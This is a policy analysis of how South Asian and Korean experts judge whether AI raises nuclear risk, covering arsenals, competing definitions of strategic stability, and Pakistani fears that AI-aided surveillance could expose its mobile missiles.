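# How South Asian and Korean Experts Assess AI and Nuclear Risk

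## The nuclear rivals, the analysts and the basic terms

Since the late 2010s, defence analysts in South Asia and on the Korean peninsula have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes nuclear war in their own regions more likely. Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons deals with the countries that lead in military AI, such as the United States and China, and the regional debate is smaller and newer. The independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) first examined the regional debate systematically in two collections of essays, both titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Saalman (2019) gathered views on East Asia, and Topychkanov (2020) gathered views on South Asia.

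### Four arsenals in two regions

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, India about 190, Pakistan about 170 and North Korea around 60, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. All four arsenals are much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which together hold some 83 per cent of the warheads available for use. Arsenal size matters to the argument about AI because a country with few weapons has more reason to fear that an enemy could find and destroy nearly all of them.

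India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and neither is a party to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, India and Pakistan dispute long stretches of their borders, and India has had armed clashes with both neighbours. Distances are short, and Topychkanov points out that in a crisis leaders would have only a few minutes to judge a warning, decide and act. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades, and India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that outside analysts believe have nuclear missions. Kristensen and Korda say both governments deliberately took steps to keep the fighting conventional, but they still regard sudden nuclear escalation as a serious danger.

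India prepares against China and Pakistan at once. Much of its recent investment has gone into longer-range missiles that seem meant for China but also alarm Pakistan. A commentary in South Asian Voices (2026), an online magazine on the region's security, describes this as a strategic chain, in which a move at one end affects the other. Many Indian authors dislike the phrase "South Asia" in nuclear matters because it leaves out China, the country that worries them most.

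India set out its nuclear command arrangements in a short official statement in 2003 (summarised in Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). Only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser provides advice to the Political Council and carries out its orders, and a Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, though it keeps the option of using them in response to a major chemical or biological attack. It threatens massive retaliation if anyone uses nuclear weapons against it. China also has a no-first-use policy, but Pakistan, whose doctrine is directed at India, does not. *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan 2019) describes how Pakistan's programme developed in secrecy and deliberate ambiguity.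 The Strategic Plans Division, a body within the military's joint headquarters, has exclusive responsibility for Pakistan's nuclear matters.

China and India have long stored most or all of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which makes a hasty launch harder. This practice may be weakening, as Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may now keep up to 34 warheads with operational forces and that India may have begun to put a few on a single submarine during occasional patrols. According to *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, a commentary from the Indian policy institute IMPRI, the Indian government has not acknowledged the estimate or any change of doctrine.

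On the Korean peninsula, only North Korea has nuclear weapons. It has declared that it will expand its arsenal "exponentially", and it probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 90 warheads. South Korea relies on extended deterrence, the US promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korean analysts therefore write about their own country's conventional forces, US nuclear forces and North Korea's reaction to both. One participant in SIPRI's East Asian workshop even said that every state in the region counts as the equivalent of a nuclear power, since those without nuclear weapons also affect whether deterrence holds.

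### The vocabulary

Both SIPRI volumes treat AI as "a catch-all term" for computing techniques for solving problems that once required human thought. They constantly refer to two kinds, machine learning and autonomy. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. Autonomy means that a machine carries out a task without a person steering it. The definition of AI is wide enough to cover both a submarine's navigation aid and a neural network that searches satellite photographs for missile launchers, so a claim about the "impact of AI" is of little use unless the reader knows which kind of system the writer means.

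Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to warn of attack, decide on nuclear use, and send or withhold the order. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States protect it largely by hiding their weapons, for example on submarines under the sea or on launchers that move from place to place. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. It depends on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means finding and watching targets with satellites, drones and other sensors. Better ISR makes counterforce more feasible, which makes the other side's second strike less certain.

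SIPRI's working definition of strategic stability is a state of affairs in which countries are confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. Because this definition depends on what countries believe, a rumour about an enemy's new sensors could damage stability even if the sensors do not work.

A dual-capable system is a missile, aircraft or drone that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear weapon. A state under attack from one cannot easily tell which kind is coming. A state that attacks one in a conventional war may destroy part of its enemy's nuclear force, perhaps without meaning to. Five countries field dual-capable missiles, by Kristensen and Korda's count, and four of the five are China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. (The other is Russia.)

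### Where AI could matter

Most people think of AI being used inside nuclear command itself, and Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI already contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. All nine nuclear-armed states keep the details secret, but analysts assume that AI mainly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces. They also assume that it stays out of launch authority, targeting and advice to leaders in a crisis. The worry is that software will misread a warning, or that officers will trust it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Russian and US participants at SIPRI's East Asian workshop raised that danger, but also gave the counter-argument that a machine that sorts data faster leaves people more time to check it.

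AI can also affect nuclear risk by strengthening conventional forces that threaten nuclear ones, even if it is never used in a nuclear weapon or command post. Maaike Verbruggen, a Dutch researcher who wrote for Topychkanov's volume, describes how this could happen. Software that searches sonar signals and satellite images raises the chance of finding a submarine or a mobile launcher. Better guidance lets a conventional missile destroy a hardened launcher that once only a nuclear warhead could have breached. A government that believes it can find and destroy its rival's weapons may be tempted to strike, and the rival, fearing this, may use its weapons before it loses them.

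AI can also distort the information that leaders see. It can produce a convincing fake satellite image of a launcher on the move, and networks of automated accounts can spread the image until public anger puts pressure on the government. An attacker might also corrupt the data from which a military system learns, which is called data poisoning. A president or prime minister who makes every decision personally could therefore still act on false information. How likely this is depends on who would want to do it, and some participants in SIPRI's South Asian workshop doubted that terrorists would use AI to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states.

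The separation matters for policy. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and retired Indian officers have also urged human oversight. A pledge of that kind covers nuclear command, but not forged photographs or drones that find missile launchers.

### The SIPRI project and its authors

The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded SIPRI's two-year project, "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability". SIPRI published a volume on the Euro-Atlantic in May 2019, one on East Asia in October 2019 and one on South Asia in April 2020, followed by a final report in June 2020. Each regional volume drew on a workshop. SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations held the East Asian workshop in Beijing on 6 and 7 September 2018, with panel discussions and small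 groups that built crisis scenarios. SIPRI and the Pathfinder Foundation held the South Asian workshop in Colombo on 25 and 26 February 2019, the same month as a crisis in which India and Pakistan both used dual-capable combat aircraft.

The essays are mostly written-up versions of talks, by those participants who agreed to contribute, and the authors speak for themselves. Nobody should take them as a survey of regional opinion. The South Asian volume has eight contributors:

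| Contributor | Country | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kritika Roy | India | Research analyst, Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, New Delhi |
| Sanatan Kulshrestha | India | Retired rear admiral |
| Saima Aman Sial | Pakistan | Senior research officer, Center for International Strategic Studies, Islamabad |
| Yanitra Kumaraguru | Sri Lanka | Law lecturer, University of Colombo; coordinator of the Sri Lankan Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
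| Malinda Meegoda | Sri Lanka | Research associate, Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute, Colombo |
| Petr Topychkanov | Russia | Senior researcher, SIPRI; the volume's editor |
| Dmitry Stefanovich | Russia | Research fellow, Russian Academy of Sciences |
| Maaike Verbruggen | Netherlands | Doctoral researcher, Brussels |

The Pakistani position in this volume is one analyst's view. The volume has no Chinese author, although China is India's larger concern, and the Russian editor wrote the general chapter on strategic stability in the region.

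South Korea is hardly better represented in the East Asian volume. Of its thirteen authors, five were Chinese, three South Korean, two Japanese, two Russian and one American. Two of the three South Koreans, Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, are nuclear engineers, and they wrote about radioactive contamination from nuclear-powered autonomous weapons such as Russia's Poseidon underwater drone. Only the third, Hwang Ji-Hwan, a political scientist at the University of Seoul, dealt with the Korean peninsula, in an essay of about four pages on machine learning in the two Koreas. Su Fei, a Chinese researcher at SIPRI who had studied in Seoul, wrote the fuller chapter on military AI on the peninsula. When SIPRI and the Swedish embassy launched the volume in Seoul in February 2020, the South Korean author on the panel was the engineer Hwang Il-Soon.

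Another limit is that the papers predate both the general use of chatbots built on large language models, which began in late 2022, and the fighting of May 2025. Their reasoning about hidden missiles and short warning times does not depend on any particular generation of software, but their descriptions of what India, Pakistan or South Korea could do with AI are tied to the technology of the time, and later work has to correct them.

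### The institutes that carried the debate on

Much of that later work comes through the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a body of former ministers, officers, diplomats and scholars that campaigns to reduce nuclear risks. APLN's *About Us* puts its membership at 190 people from 26 countries. It convenes "Track 2" meetings, where unofficial experts from rival states talk, and "Track 1.5" meetings, which officials also join. Former Australian diplomats and academics started the network in 2011, with early funding mainly from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington. Its Seoul office opened fully in September 2019, and APLN's *Our History* describes close relations since then with South Korea's unification and foreign ministries, both of which have supported the network's projects. Its first full-time executive director, Moon Chung-in, was special adviser to the South Korean president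 when he took the post.

APLN has since commissioned policy briefs on AI from the region's own analysts. The collection *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks* includes Manpreet Sethi on deterrence stability, Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat on escalation, Suon Choi on South Korea's military and Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi on Japan's. It gives Indian and South Korean analysts more room than the SIPRI volumes did, but none of these five authors is Pakistani.

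For Pakistan, the main source is the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, which employed Sial. Founded in 2010, it calls itself private, independent and non-partisan. CISS's *Executive Director's Message* contrasts it with the city's other think tanks, which are mostly government-run and, in the director's view, have to present the government's positions. The director also thanks the centre's sponsors without naming them. A writer in the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times has complained that the country's think tanks keep quiet about who funds them.

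The centre's staff list suggests that it is close to the state. Anum A. Khan, an associate director, worked at the Strategic Plans Division from 2013 to July 2023, according to her Lowy Institute author profile, *Anum A. Khan*. CISS also lists Ayesha Abbasi, a researcher who came from the same arms control branch. The centre's journal has published *South Asia in Transition*, an article by a retired lieutenant general who once ran the division and now advises Pakistan's National Command Authority. The centre's arguments are therefore probably close to the views of Pakistan's nuclear planners, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason not to treat them as outside criticism.

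India has a wider range of institutes. The Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, where Roy worked, and the Centre for Air Power Studies both have government patronage. The Observer Research Foundation, which hosted an APLN meeting on the region's nuclear tensions in 2017, is freer to disagree, though it too needs official goodwill to stay relevant. Serving officials mostly stay out of the discussion. Saalman's 2026 study found that almost all the participants are academics and retired military men, and that India's AI task forces and envoys are reluctant to discuss nuclear applications.

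The South Korean defence institutes that appear in the 2019 volume mainly build military AI: the army's AI Research and Development Center, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and a research centre for national defence and AI. Their work is good evidence of what the country is developing, but less useful for judging whether that development is wise.

### Limits of the evidence

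Everyone in this debate works from open sources. Even the warhead numbers are estimates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) bases its figures on government statements and budgets, press and think-tank reports, and commercial satellite images. The evidence on AI in NC3 is far weaker than the evidence on missiles, because satellites can photograph a missile garrison but not the software in a command post.

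Official papers seldom supply the missing information. India's defence production department issued a long survey of military AI in July 2022, but Saalman notes that it does not contain the word "nuclear". Pakistan publishes even less. Topychkanov concludes that anyone who studies its military AI must rely on indirect indicators, whereas the Indian press gives at least a sense of the scale of Indian programmes. India looks well ahead of Pakistan, and probably is, but some of its apparent lead may reflect greater publicity. Hwang Ji-Hwan had the same difficulty with both Koreas, where a lack of transparency hides the military purpose of much research that looks civilian.

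Analysts also censor themselves. Topychkanov writes that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid exploring how their own country might use a nuclear weapon or suffer a breach of nuclear security, because others may accuse them of exposing its vulnerabilities. This tilts the literature toward warnings about the other country. A Pakistani analyst can warn about Indian sensors, or an Indian analyst about Pakistani recklessness, without risking that accusation at home. Passages in which analysts doubt their own side's systems are rarer and deserve more weight.

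## What regional analysts mean by strategic stability

Analysts in the region largely agree that AI could upset strategic stability, but they define it differently. Some mean only the balance between nuclear forces, while others include conventional armies, the Kashmir dispute or India's partnership with the United States. Analysts can therefore disagree about whether the same surveillance drone is dangerous because they are using different definitions.

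Sameer Ali Khan (2023), in *Exploring the Meaning of Strategic Stability in the South Asian Context*, orders the term's meanings from narrow to broad, using a scale from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment. At the narrow end, strategic stability means that no state has a reason to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). A broader meaning is that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other, and the broadest is that they live in peace and harmony. SIPRI's working definition, based on a state's confidence in its own deterrent, is near the narrow end, though it includes conventional and cyber threats to that deterrent as well as nuclear ones.

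### The Cold War checklist

Topychkanov starts from six elements that kept the superpowers' relationship stable, a list he draws from a 2009 study by James Russell. India and Pakistan match it only in part:

| Element | United States and Soviet Union | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | Both accepted that neither could win a nuclear war, and implicitly accepted parity | Broadly present |
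| Limits on arms | An agreed process controlled the numbers of offensive weapons | Absent |
| Redundant second strikes | Each had more than enough surviving weapons to retaliate | Disputed |
| Crisis communication | Channels stood ready for confrontations | Present, through a military hotline |
| Confidence-building measures | They made the political atmosphere more cooperative | Present, but without verification |
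| Acceptance of rivalry | Competition and conflict could coexist within the relationship | Doubtful |

On mutual destruction, Topychkanov finds that neither optimists nor pessimists think India or Pakistan would start a nuclear war on purpose. The pessimists worry about repeated confrontations and immature warning and control systems, while the optimists trust in the low readiness of both arsenals in peacetime.

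Arms limits are missing partly because officials saw no need for them. In interviews in 2011, Indian and Pakistani officials told Topychkanov that each country roughly knew what the other could build, and that a policy of minimum deterrence ruled out an arms race. Pakistan would still like a deal. Shafeeq (2023) points out in *Strategic instability* that Pakistan has proposed regional arms control on and off since the 1970s, and that India usually refuses because it regards China as the main threat.

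The experts disagree about which states have a second-strike capability. Topychkanov wrote in April 2020 that India did not yet have an effective one, such as submarine-launched missiles. Five months later the Indian analyst Manpreet Sethi (2020), in *Complexities of Achieving Strategic Stability in Southern Asia*, wrote that China, India and Pakistan had each built a secure one. Khan makes a similar claim for Pakistan, whose land-based launchers are all mobile and which has tested a cruise missile for submarines. The experts may be using different standards. The superpowers had weapons to spare, but a small arsenal can deter if an attacker cannot be sure of finding all of it. Deterrence by this lower standard depends on keeping weapons hidden, which makes it the kind that AI threatens.

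### The stability–instability paradox

It is harder to say whether India and Pakistan accept their rivalry. India has blamed Pakistan for several terrorist attacks on Indian soil. Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan contributor to Topychkanov's volume, notes that neither superpower blamed the other for a terrorist attack on its own soil. Meegoda says security experts often explain the relationship between India and Pakistan with the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons make all-out war less likely and limited conflict more likely.

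Each side accuses the other of exploiting this. Sethi argues that Pakistan supports terrorist attacks on India and relies on the fear of nuclear escalation to hold back the Indian army. She cites the view that Pakistan wants "managed instability" because real stability would take away its cover. Khan makes the same complaint about India's Cold Start doctrine, a plan for a limited ground attack that assumes Pakistan would not respond with nuclear weapons.

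The scholar S. Paul Kapur, whom Khan quotes, measures strategic stability by the probability that a conventional conflict turns nuclear. He adds that if this probability is low, Pakistan's nuclear weapons do less to deter a conventional attack. Pakistan, as the weaker side, therefore gets some deterrent benefit from the risk of escalation. So AI that made nuclear escalation less likely, for instance by improving early warning, might also make a limited attack look safer. Sethi thinks stability is already under growing strain. She writes that since India's strikes on Pakistani territory in 2016 and 2019, both governments have acted as if they can raise and lower the risk at will.

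### South Asia or Southern Asia

Experts also disagree about what to call the region. For *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges* (2021), Saalman and Topychkanov interviewed 119 experts from five countries in 2020, 33 of them Indian. They report that most of the Indians considered "Southern Asia", which includes China, the correct term, but the footnote for this cites interviews on just five dates, so "most" may overstate the share. Indian military and nuclear experts spoke of a "two-front" problem. One nuclear expert drew two triangles that meet at China, with Russia and the United States above it and India and Pakistan below.

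Scholars outside India have moved the same way. Toby Dalton argued for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) that India's problem is clearer when viewed as a triangle than through the Cold War habit of studying rivals in pairs. When Dalton published *Plus ça Change* in 2022, most of the literature accepted that deterrence had several layers but disagreed over how to model them. Some scholars described a strategic chain and others a "nuclear trilemma", in which a step against one rival makes another less secure. Yuan (2022), in *External and Domestic Drivers of Nuclear Trilemma in Southern Asia*, still treats the India–China and India–Pakistan conflicts as separate, but considers it inadequate to manage them bilaterally because China backs Pakistan while India has drawn closer to the United States.

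Pakistani writers often resist treating the region's rivalries as a triangle. The CISS commentary *Is Strategic Trilemma a Right Way Forward for Understanding South Asia* argues that analysts should keep the two pairs of rivals separate because joining them into one problem makes arms control harder. Even after the fighting of May 2025, *Strategic landscape of South Asia-Pahalgam conflict*, a commentary in Pakistan's Express Tribune, described the region mainly as a balance between India and Pakistan.

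China tends to leave itself out of discussions of nuclear stability in South Asia. Lora Saalman, writing for SIPRI on Chinese sources, describes analysts who see no nuclear tension with India, concentrate on the United States, and put India and Pakistan in a separate category as states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing has also cited the treaty as a reason not to discuss nuclear matters with New Delhi.

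Each of the three positions suits the government concerned. Treating stability as a matter among India, Pakistan and China gives India a reason not to make a deal with Pakistan alone. Treating it as a matter between India and Pakistan lets Pakistan count the whole Indian arsenal as a threat to itself. China avoids talks with India by leaving itself out. The three-country view is the better description, because India does prepare for China, and an analyst who ignores that will misread why India buys a particular sensor or missile. Pakistan still has to deal with what the system can do, whatever India's reason for buying it.

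### Why Pakistan counts conventional forces

Pakistan's National Command Authority, the country's top nuclear decision-making body, has never officially defined strategic stability, according to Khan, but its statements give a good idea of what it means by the term. In December 2017 it listed India's "massive arms build-up in the conventional domain" among the things undermining stability, along with missile defence and nuclear weapons in the Indian Ocean.

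Pakistan's nuclear weapons are meant to deter India's stronger conventional army. Khan puts India's defence budget at about $72 billion and Pakistan's at about $11 billion. If the gap widens, Pakistan could face defeat sooner in a conventional war, and so might have to consider using nuclear weapons sooner. Khan adds that crises between India and Pakistan have begun with conventional or smaller clashes, and he thinks a surprise nuclear attack is unlikely. If so, a definition of strategic stability that focuses on preventing such an attack would leave out the most likely route to nuclear war.

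Some Pakistanis define stability more broadly. Zahir Kazmi, whom Khan identifies as head of the arms control branch of the Strategic Plans Division, defined it as a situation in which Pakistan trusts India to be serious about settling territorial disputes and is confident that India's partnerships with developed countries do not come at Pakistan's expense. In return, India must be confident that Pakistan will settle disputes without an "alleged indirect strategy", presumably a reference to militant groups. Kazmi thus treats progress in settling territorial disputes as part of stability, whereas Gurmeet Kanwal, a retired Indian brigadier, included them in his definition as the background against which deterrence has to work.

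Khan says India's government does not use the term "strategic stability" in its official communications. Pakistani analysts worry about India's conventional forces, but Sethi replies that terrorism and China's growing strength leave India little room to address that concern. She has a point, since an Indian army large enough to face China will always look too large to Pakistan. The Pakistani argument is strongest for conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear launchers or defeat Pakistan quickly, and weaker for Indian military spending in general.

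### How much is a credible minimum

India and Pakistan have both declared a policy of credible minimum deterrence, which means keeping the smallest arsenal that will reliably deter an attack. Topychkanov shows that India wants to prevent any state from using weapons of mass destruction against it, while Pakistan wants to prevent a critical war in which India uses conventional weapons as well.

Sethi defines India's minimum deterrent as the least that would cause unacceptable damage, so a small force is enough. She argues that such a force, combined with a promise not to strike first, gives opponents no reason to fire early. Topychkanov is less sure, because India's minimum deterrent also calls for survivable forces, early warning, robust command and constant planning, and he sees no clear limit to what credibility might require. He also reports that many experts doubt India's no-first-use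 promise, partly because India is developing missile defences. Sethi says minimum deterrence requires states to reject missile defence, though she believes none of the three countries has a system that could blunt a nuclear attack.

*The strategic triangular dilemma in South Asia*, a Pakistani commentary in The Express Tribune, observes that an Indian nuclear force credible against China may not be minimal against Pakistan.

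Pakistan's minimum also changes. Topychkanov writes that its deployments depend on the risk that an enemy will destroy its weapons before launch or intercept them afterwards. AI could raise both risks by improving surveillance and missile defence. This could persuade Pakistan that it needs more weapons even if India added no warheads, and each government could still sincerely say that it kept only the minimum.

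### Complex strategic stability and South Korea

Cai Cuihong, a Chinese contributor to Saalman's East Asian volume, gives the broadest definition in the two SIPRI volumes. Cai argues that the nuclear stability of the Cold War has grown into "complex strategic stability", a balance that covers the whole strategic relationship between states, including conventional forces, and involves many actors besides the two superpowers. Her main reason is that nuclear weapons protect only a country's core territory from large-scale attack, and a great power needs other means to protect its other interests.

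Cai links a very long list of factors to strategic stability, including cybersecurity, regional conflicts, energy, diplomatic influence, economic dependence and scientific development. She sorts them into technical, behavioural and institutional factors, and treats AI mainly as a technical one. But she also examines AI's effects on the economy and society, even on medical care and care for the elderly, because these contribute to a country's strategic competitiveness.

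This approach is attractive in East Asia because a purely nuclear balance leaves out South Korea, whose conventional forces can threaten the North's nuclear weapons. The remark at the Beijing workshop that every state in the region counts as the equivalent of a nuclear power is correct about this kind of influence, but it misrepresents South Korea's position because Seoul has no nuclear weapons of its own with which to retaliate.

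South Korea is relevant to strategic stability even without Cai's full list. Under Acton's narrow definition, South Korean missiles matter if they give North Korea a reason to fire first. SIPRI's definition explicitly covers them as conventional means of undermining a nuclear deterrent. Read literally, though, SIPRI's definition is awkward for Seoul, because it makes stability depend partly on North Korea's confidence that its nuclear weapons would survive, and South Korean forces that can destroy those weapons reduce that confidence.

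### One surveillance system, several verdicts

Suppose India fields an AI-aided surveillance system to watch Chinese missile forces, and the same satellites and drones can also see Pakistan. The definitions give different answers:

| Meaning of stability | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to strike first or build up (Acton) | Whether India could find and hit launchers fast enough to tempt it or frighten Pakistan, or whether Pakistan adds weapons | Destabilising only if one of these happens |
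| Confidence in the deterrent (SIPRI) | What Pakistan believes the system can do | Destabilising once Pakistan doubts it can hide, even if the software is poor |
| Survivable arsenals and mutual vulnerability (Sethi) | Whether Pakistan still trusts its retaliatory force and India remains exposed to it | Stable for now; worse if India adds effective missile defence |
| Conventional balance and disputes included (Pakistan's command authority, Kazmi) | Whether the system widens India's lead or comes from a foreign partnership that harms Pakistan | Destabilising even if it never finds a launcher |
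| Complex strategic stability (Cai) | All the military, political and economic effects together | No clear verdict |

Within the regional triangle, the same technology can affect the India-Pakistan and India-China rivalries differently. Indian and Chinese experts told Saalman and Topychkanov that nuclear escalation between their countries was unthinkable, so sensors that alarm Pakistan might cause little concern in China. Saalman and Topychkanov warn that this view assumes India and China have matching nuclear postures, an assumption that needs closer examination.

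The system could also do some good. Cai expects better surveillance to raise fears of a disarming strike but also to increase mutual confidence through transparency. Topychkanov suggests that AI-aided satellite images could help the three countries interpret each other's actions correctly. Pakistan would benefit if India shared the images, or if India could see from them during a crisis that Pakistani launchers had not moved. But Pakistan would still have to worry about how India might use the images in a war.

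Cai separates stability from the pursuit of strategic advantage, and she says that disagreements are compatible with stability as long as they do not affect the overall relationship. But she does not say how to weigh a more vulnerable missile force against, say, a stronger economy, so almost any use of AI can count as both good and bad for stability.

Khan sees a similar danger in talks between the United States and China, where a broad agenda could cover every issue without progress on any of them. Yet he wants any useful arrangement between India and Pakistan to provide for settling their disputes, especially Kashmir, and that requirement invites the same deadlock. A more workable approach is to look for causes of instability as widely as Cai does, then ask whether each one gives a government a reason to use nuclear weapons first or to doubt that it could retaliate. This test would include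 the conventional missiles of India and South Korea but exclude care for the elderly.

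## Pakistani assessments: AI as a threat to hidden and mobile nuclear forces

Pakistani analysts mainly fear that AI will help India find Pakistan's hidden missiles and so weaken Pakistan's ability to retaliate. Saima Aman Sial of CISS made this argument in 2020 in Topychkanov's volume. Pakistani writers have since repeated much of the argument and added new evidence, though one of them, Zafar Khan, doubts that the technology will work as well as its supporters expect.

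### Sial's argument

Sial's reasoning has four steps:

1. Pakistan's nuclear weapons survive through concealment and mobility. India is so close that they are already hard to hide and easy to strike.
2. AI improves surveillance, automatic target recognition and the precision of conventional missiles, so India could find and destroy more of them.
3. India is moving towards counterforce and pre-emption, so it would have a use for this ability.
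4. Pakistan will therefore invest in stronger defences or in more mobile launchers that can avoid detection, and both countries may keep their weapons readier to fire.

Sial's evidence that India is moving towards counterforce is mostly a list of weapons. India is building two missile interceptors and agreed to buy five regiments of the Russian S-400 air defence system for $5.2 billion. Missile defence matters for counterforce because a disarming strike would probably miss some of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and India would want to intercept any that Pakistan fired back. In March 2019 India shot down one of its own satellites. It has also fitted BrahMos cruise missiles to fighter aircraft and is extending their range. In 2017 it put 104 satellites into orbit with one rocket, which Sial takes as a sign that it could put several warheads on one missile.

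Sial says it is too early to judge AI's long-term effects definitively, and she treats submarine-hunting underwater drones as a future threat.

### A worked example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Pakistan has 40 mobile launchers, each with one missile and one warhead, and India tries to destroy them all before any can fire. If India has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others, 4 survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is about 98.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). If India's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the average number of survivors falls to 0.4 and the chance that at least one survives falls to about 33 per cent.

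Most of the danger therefore lies in the last few percentage points of India's chance of destroying a given launcher. Indian surveillance can be very good and still leave Pakistan almost certain to retaliate. To destroy a launcher, India must also complete the whole attack by finding it, tracking it and then hitting it. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, India destroys a given launcher only 73 per cent of the time, and about 11 of the 40 survive.

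"Independently" means that finding one launcher does not help India find the others. In practice launchers share garrisons, roads and routines, so a program that learns one routine may expose many launchers at once. This is correlated detection, and it can change the result a great deal even when the average stays the same:

| Assumption | Average survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
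| 40 launchers, each destroyed independently with probability 0.9 | 4 | 98.5% |
| 8 groups of 5, each group destroyed or missed as a whole, probability 0.9 | 4 | 57% |
| All 40 destroyed or missed together, probability 0.9 | 4 | 10% |
| 40 launchers, each destroyed independently with probability 0.99 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 80 launchers, each destroyed independently with probability 0.99 | 0.8 | 55% |

If all 40 either survive or are destroyed together, India has a 90 per cent chance of complete success and a 10 per cent chance of facing the entire force. Few governments would take that risk in peacetime, but one that believed Pakistan was about to fire might. Correlation can also help Pakistan, since a decoy that works against the software once may work everywhere.

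If Indian missile defences could intercept half of the surviving Pakistani missiles, the chance of at least one getting through would fall from 98.5 to 87 per cent in the first case, and from 33 to 18 per cent when the probability of destruction is 0.99.

### How well Pakistan can hide its launchers

India does not need AI to find Pakistan's missile bases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used commercial satellite images to identify at least six that might have a nuclear role, and launchers are regularly visible at some of them. One garrison, 85 kilometres from the Indian border, could hold about 50 launchers, though support vehicles probably use some of the spaces. The images seldom show whether a base is nuclear or conventional, and they cannot show what is inside the underground facilities at several sites.

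Concealment therefore depends on launchers leaving their bases before an attack. Pakistan would need time to do this because it stores warheads away from the missiles. A former director of its missile complex said in 2013 that each warhead is kept in three or four parts at three or four locations. A surprise attack would find many launchers still in their garages, a situation close to the correlated cases in the table. After several days of tension, the launchers could be spread across the country.

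Pakistan would probably get those days. In 2025, India waited from the terrorist attack of 22 April until 7 May before it struck. However, Sial's first step gives only temporary protection. That protection starts only after Pakistan has begun to move its weapons, and India may mistake the movement for preparation to fire.

Submarines would be a more permanent hiding place, but Pakistan has no nuclear-powered submarine and has not announced a test of its submarine-launched cruise missile since 2018, so for now the argument is about vehicles on land.

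### The evidence on Indian AI

The best public evidence comes from Rajiv Kumar Sahni, an Indian general who ran the army's information systems during the fighting of May 2025. He told reporters that the army had combined 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements with live feeds. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, he said this gave 94 per cent accuracy in locating "a gun or missile unit" on the border.

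The figure is hard to interpret because Sahni was describing his own service's success, and the article does not say how close a prediction had to be or how many predictions the army made. He was also describing forces near the border, which are easier to watch than launchers hidden far inland. Still, 26 years of movement records could reveal shared routines. Four or five of Pakistan's garrisons for short-range, nuclear-capable missiles are also along that border, so a system built to find artillery could find those missiles too.

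India would need to keep tracking a mobile launcher after finding it. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for an hour after a satellite passes could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was seen. Software can search the next image faster, but India must first collect that image. A January 2026 article in South Asian Voices reports that India wants to fast-track 52 surveillance satellites over five years and buy high-altitude aircraft that do a similar job. These would shorten the gaps between images. The article also notes that the same satellites can be used for both battlefield targeting and monitoring strategic forces, so Pakistan could not easily tell which purpose they served.

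In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), who taught and studied at universities in Islamabad, draw a different warning from Sahni's claim of 94 per cent accuracy. They say it means that one strike in seventeen is potentially wrong, and that one wrong strike on a dual-capable system could have irreversible consequences. The arithmetic is correct, but Sahni was describing how accurately the army located units, and he said that people remained in the loop before a strike, so a wrong location would not always lead to a wrong strike. Nazir and Imtiaz also say that India has moved faster on AI than it publicly admits. Their examples are a warship management system, threat-evaluation software and an unmanned combat aircraft, but they don't connect any of these to the search for mobile missiles.

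The danger they describe doesn't depend on the exact error rate. An April 2026 commentary they link to in South Asian Voices explains it more fully. Rockets, artillery and missiles can look alike to sensors, and a program trained on old records may pick outdated targets. Pakistan could then interpret a mistaken strike on a conventional launcher as the start of an attack on its nuclear force.

This argument is newer than Sial's and partly conflicts with it. Sial fears Indian AI that works well, while Nazir and Imtiaz fear Indian AI that makes mistakes, so more accurate software would ease their concern but add to hers.

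### Zafar Khan's doubts

Zafar Khan, who heads a think tank in Quetta, gave the most sceptical Pakistani assessment in CISS's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, the proceedings of a conference in Islamabad. They give its date as April 2024, but speakers mention events from 2025, so the printed year is probably wrong. Khan talks about the 2019 crisis but doesn't mention the fighting of May 2025.

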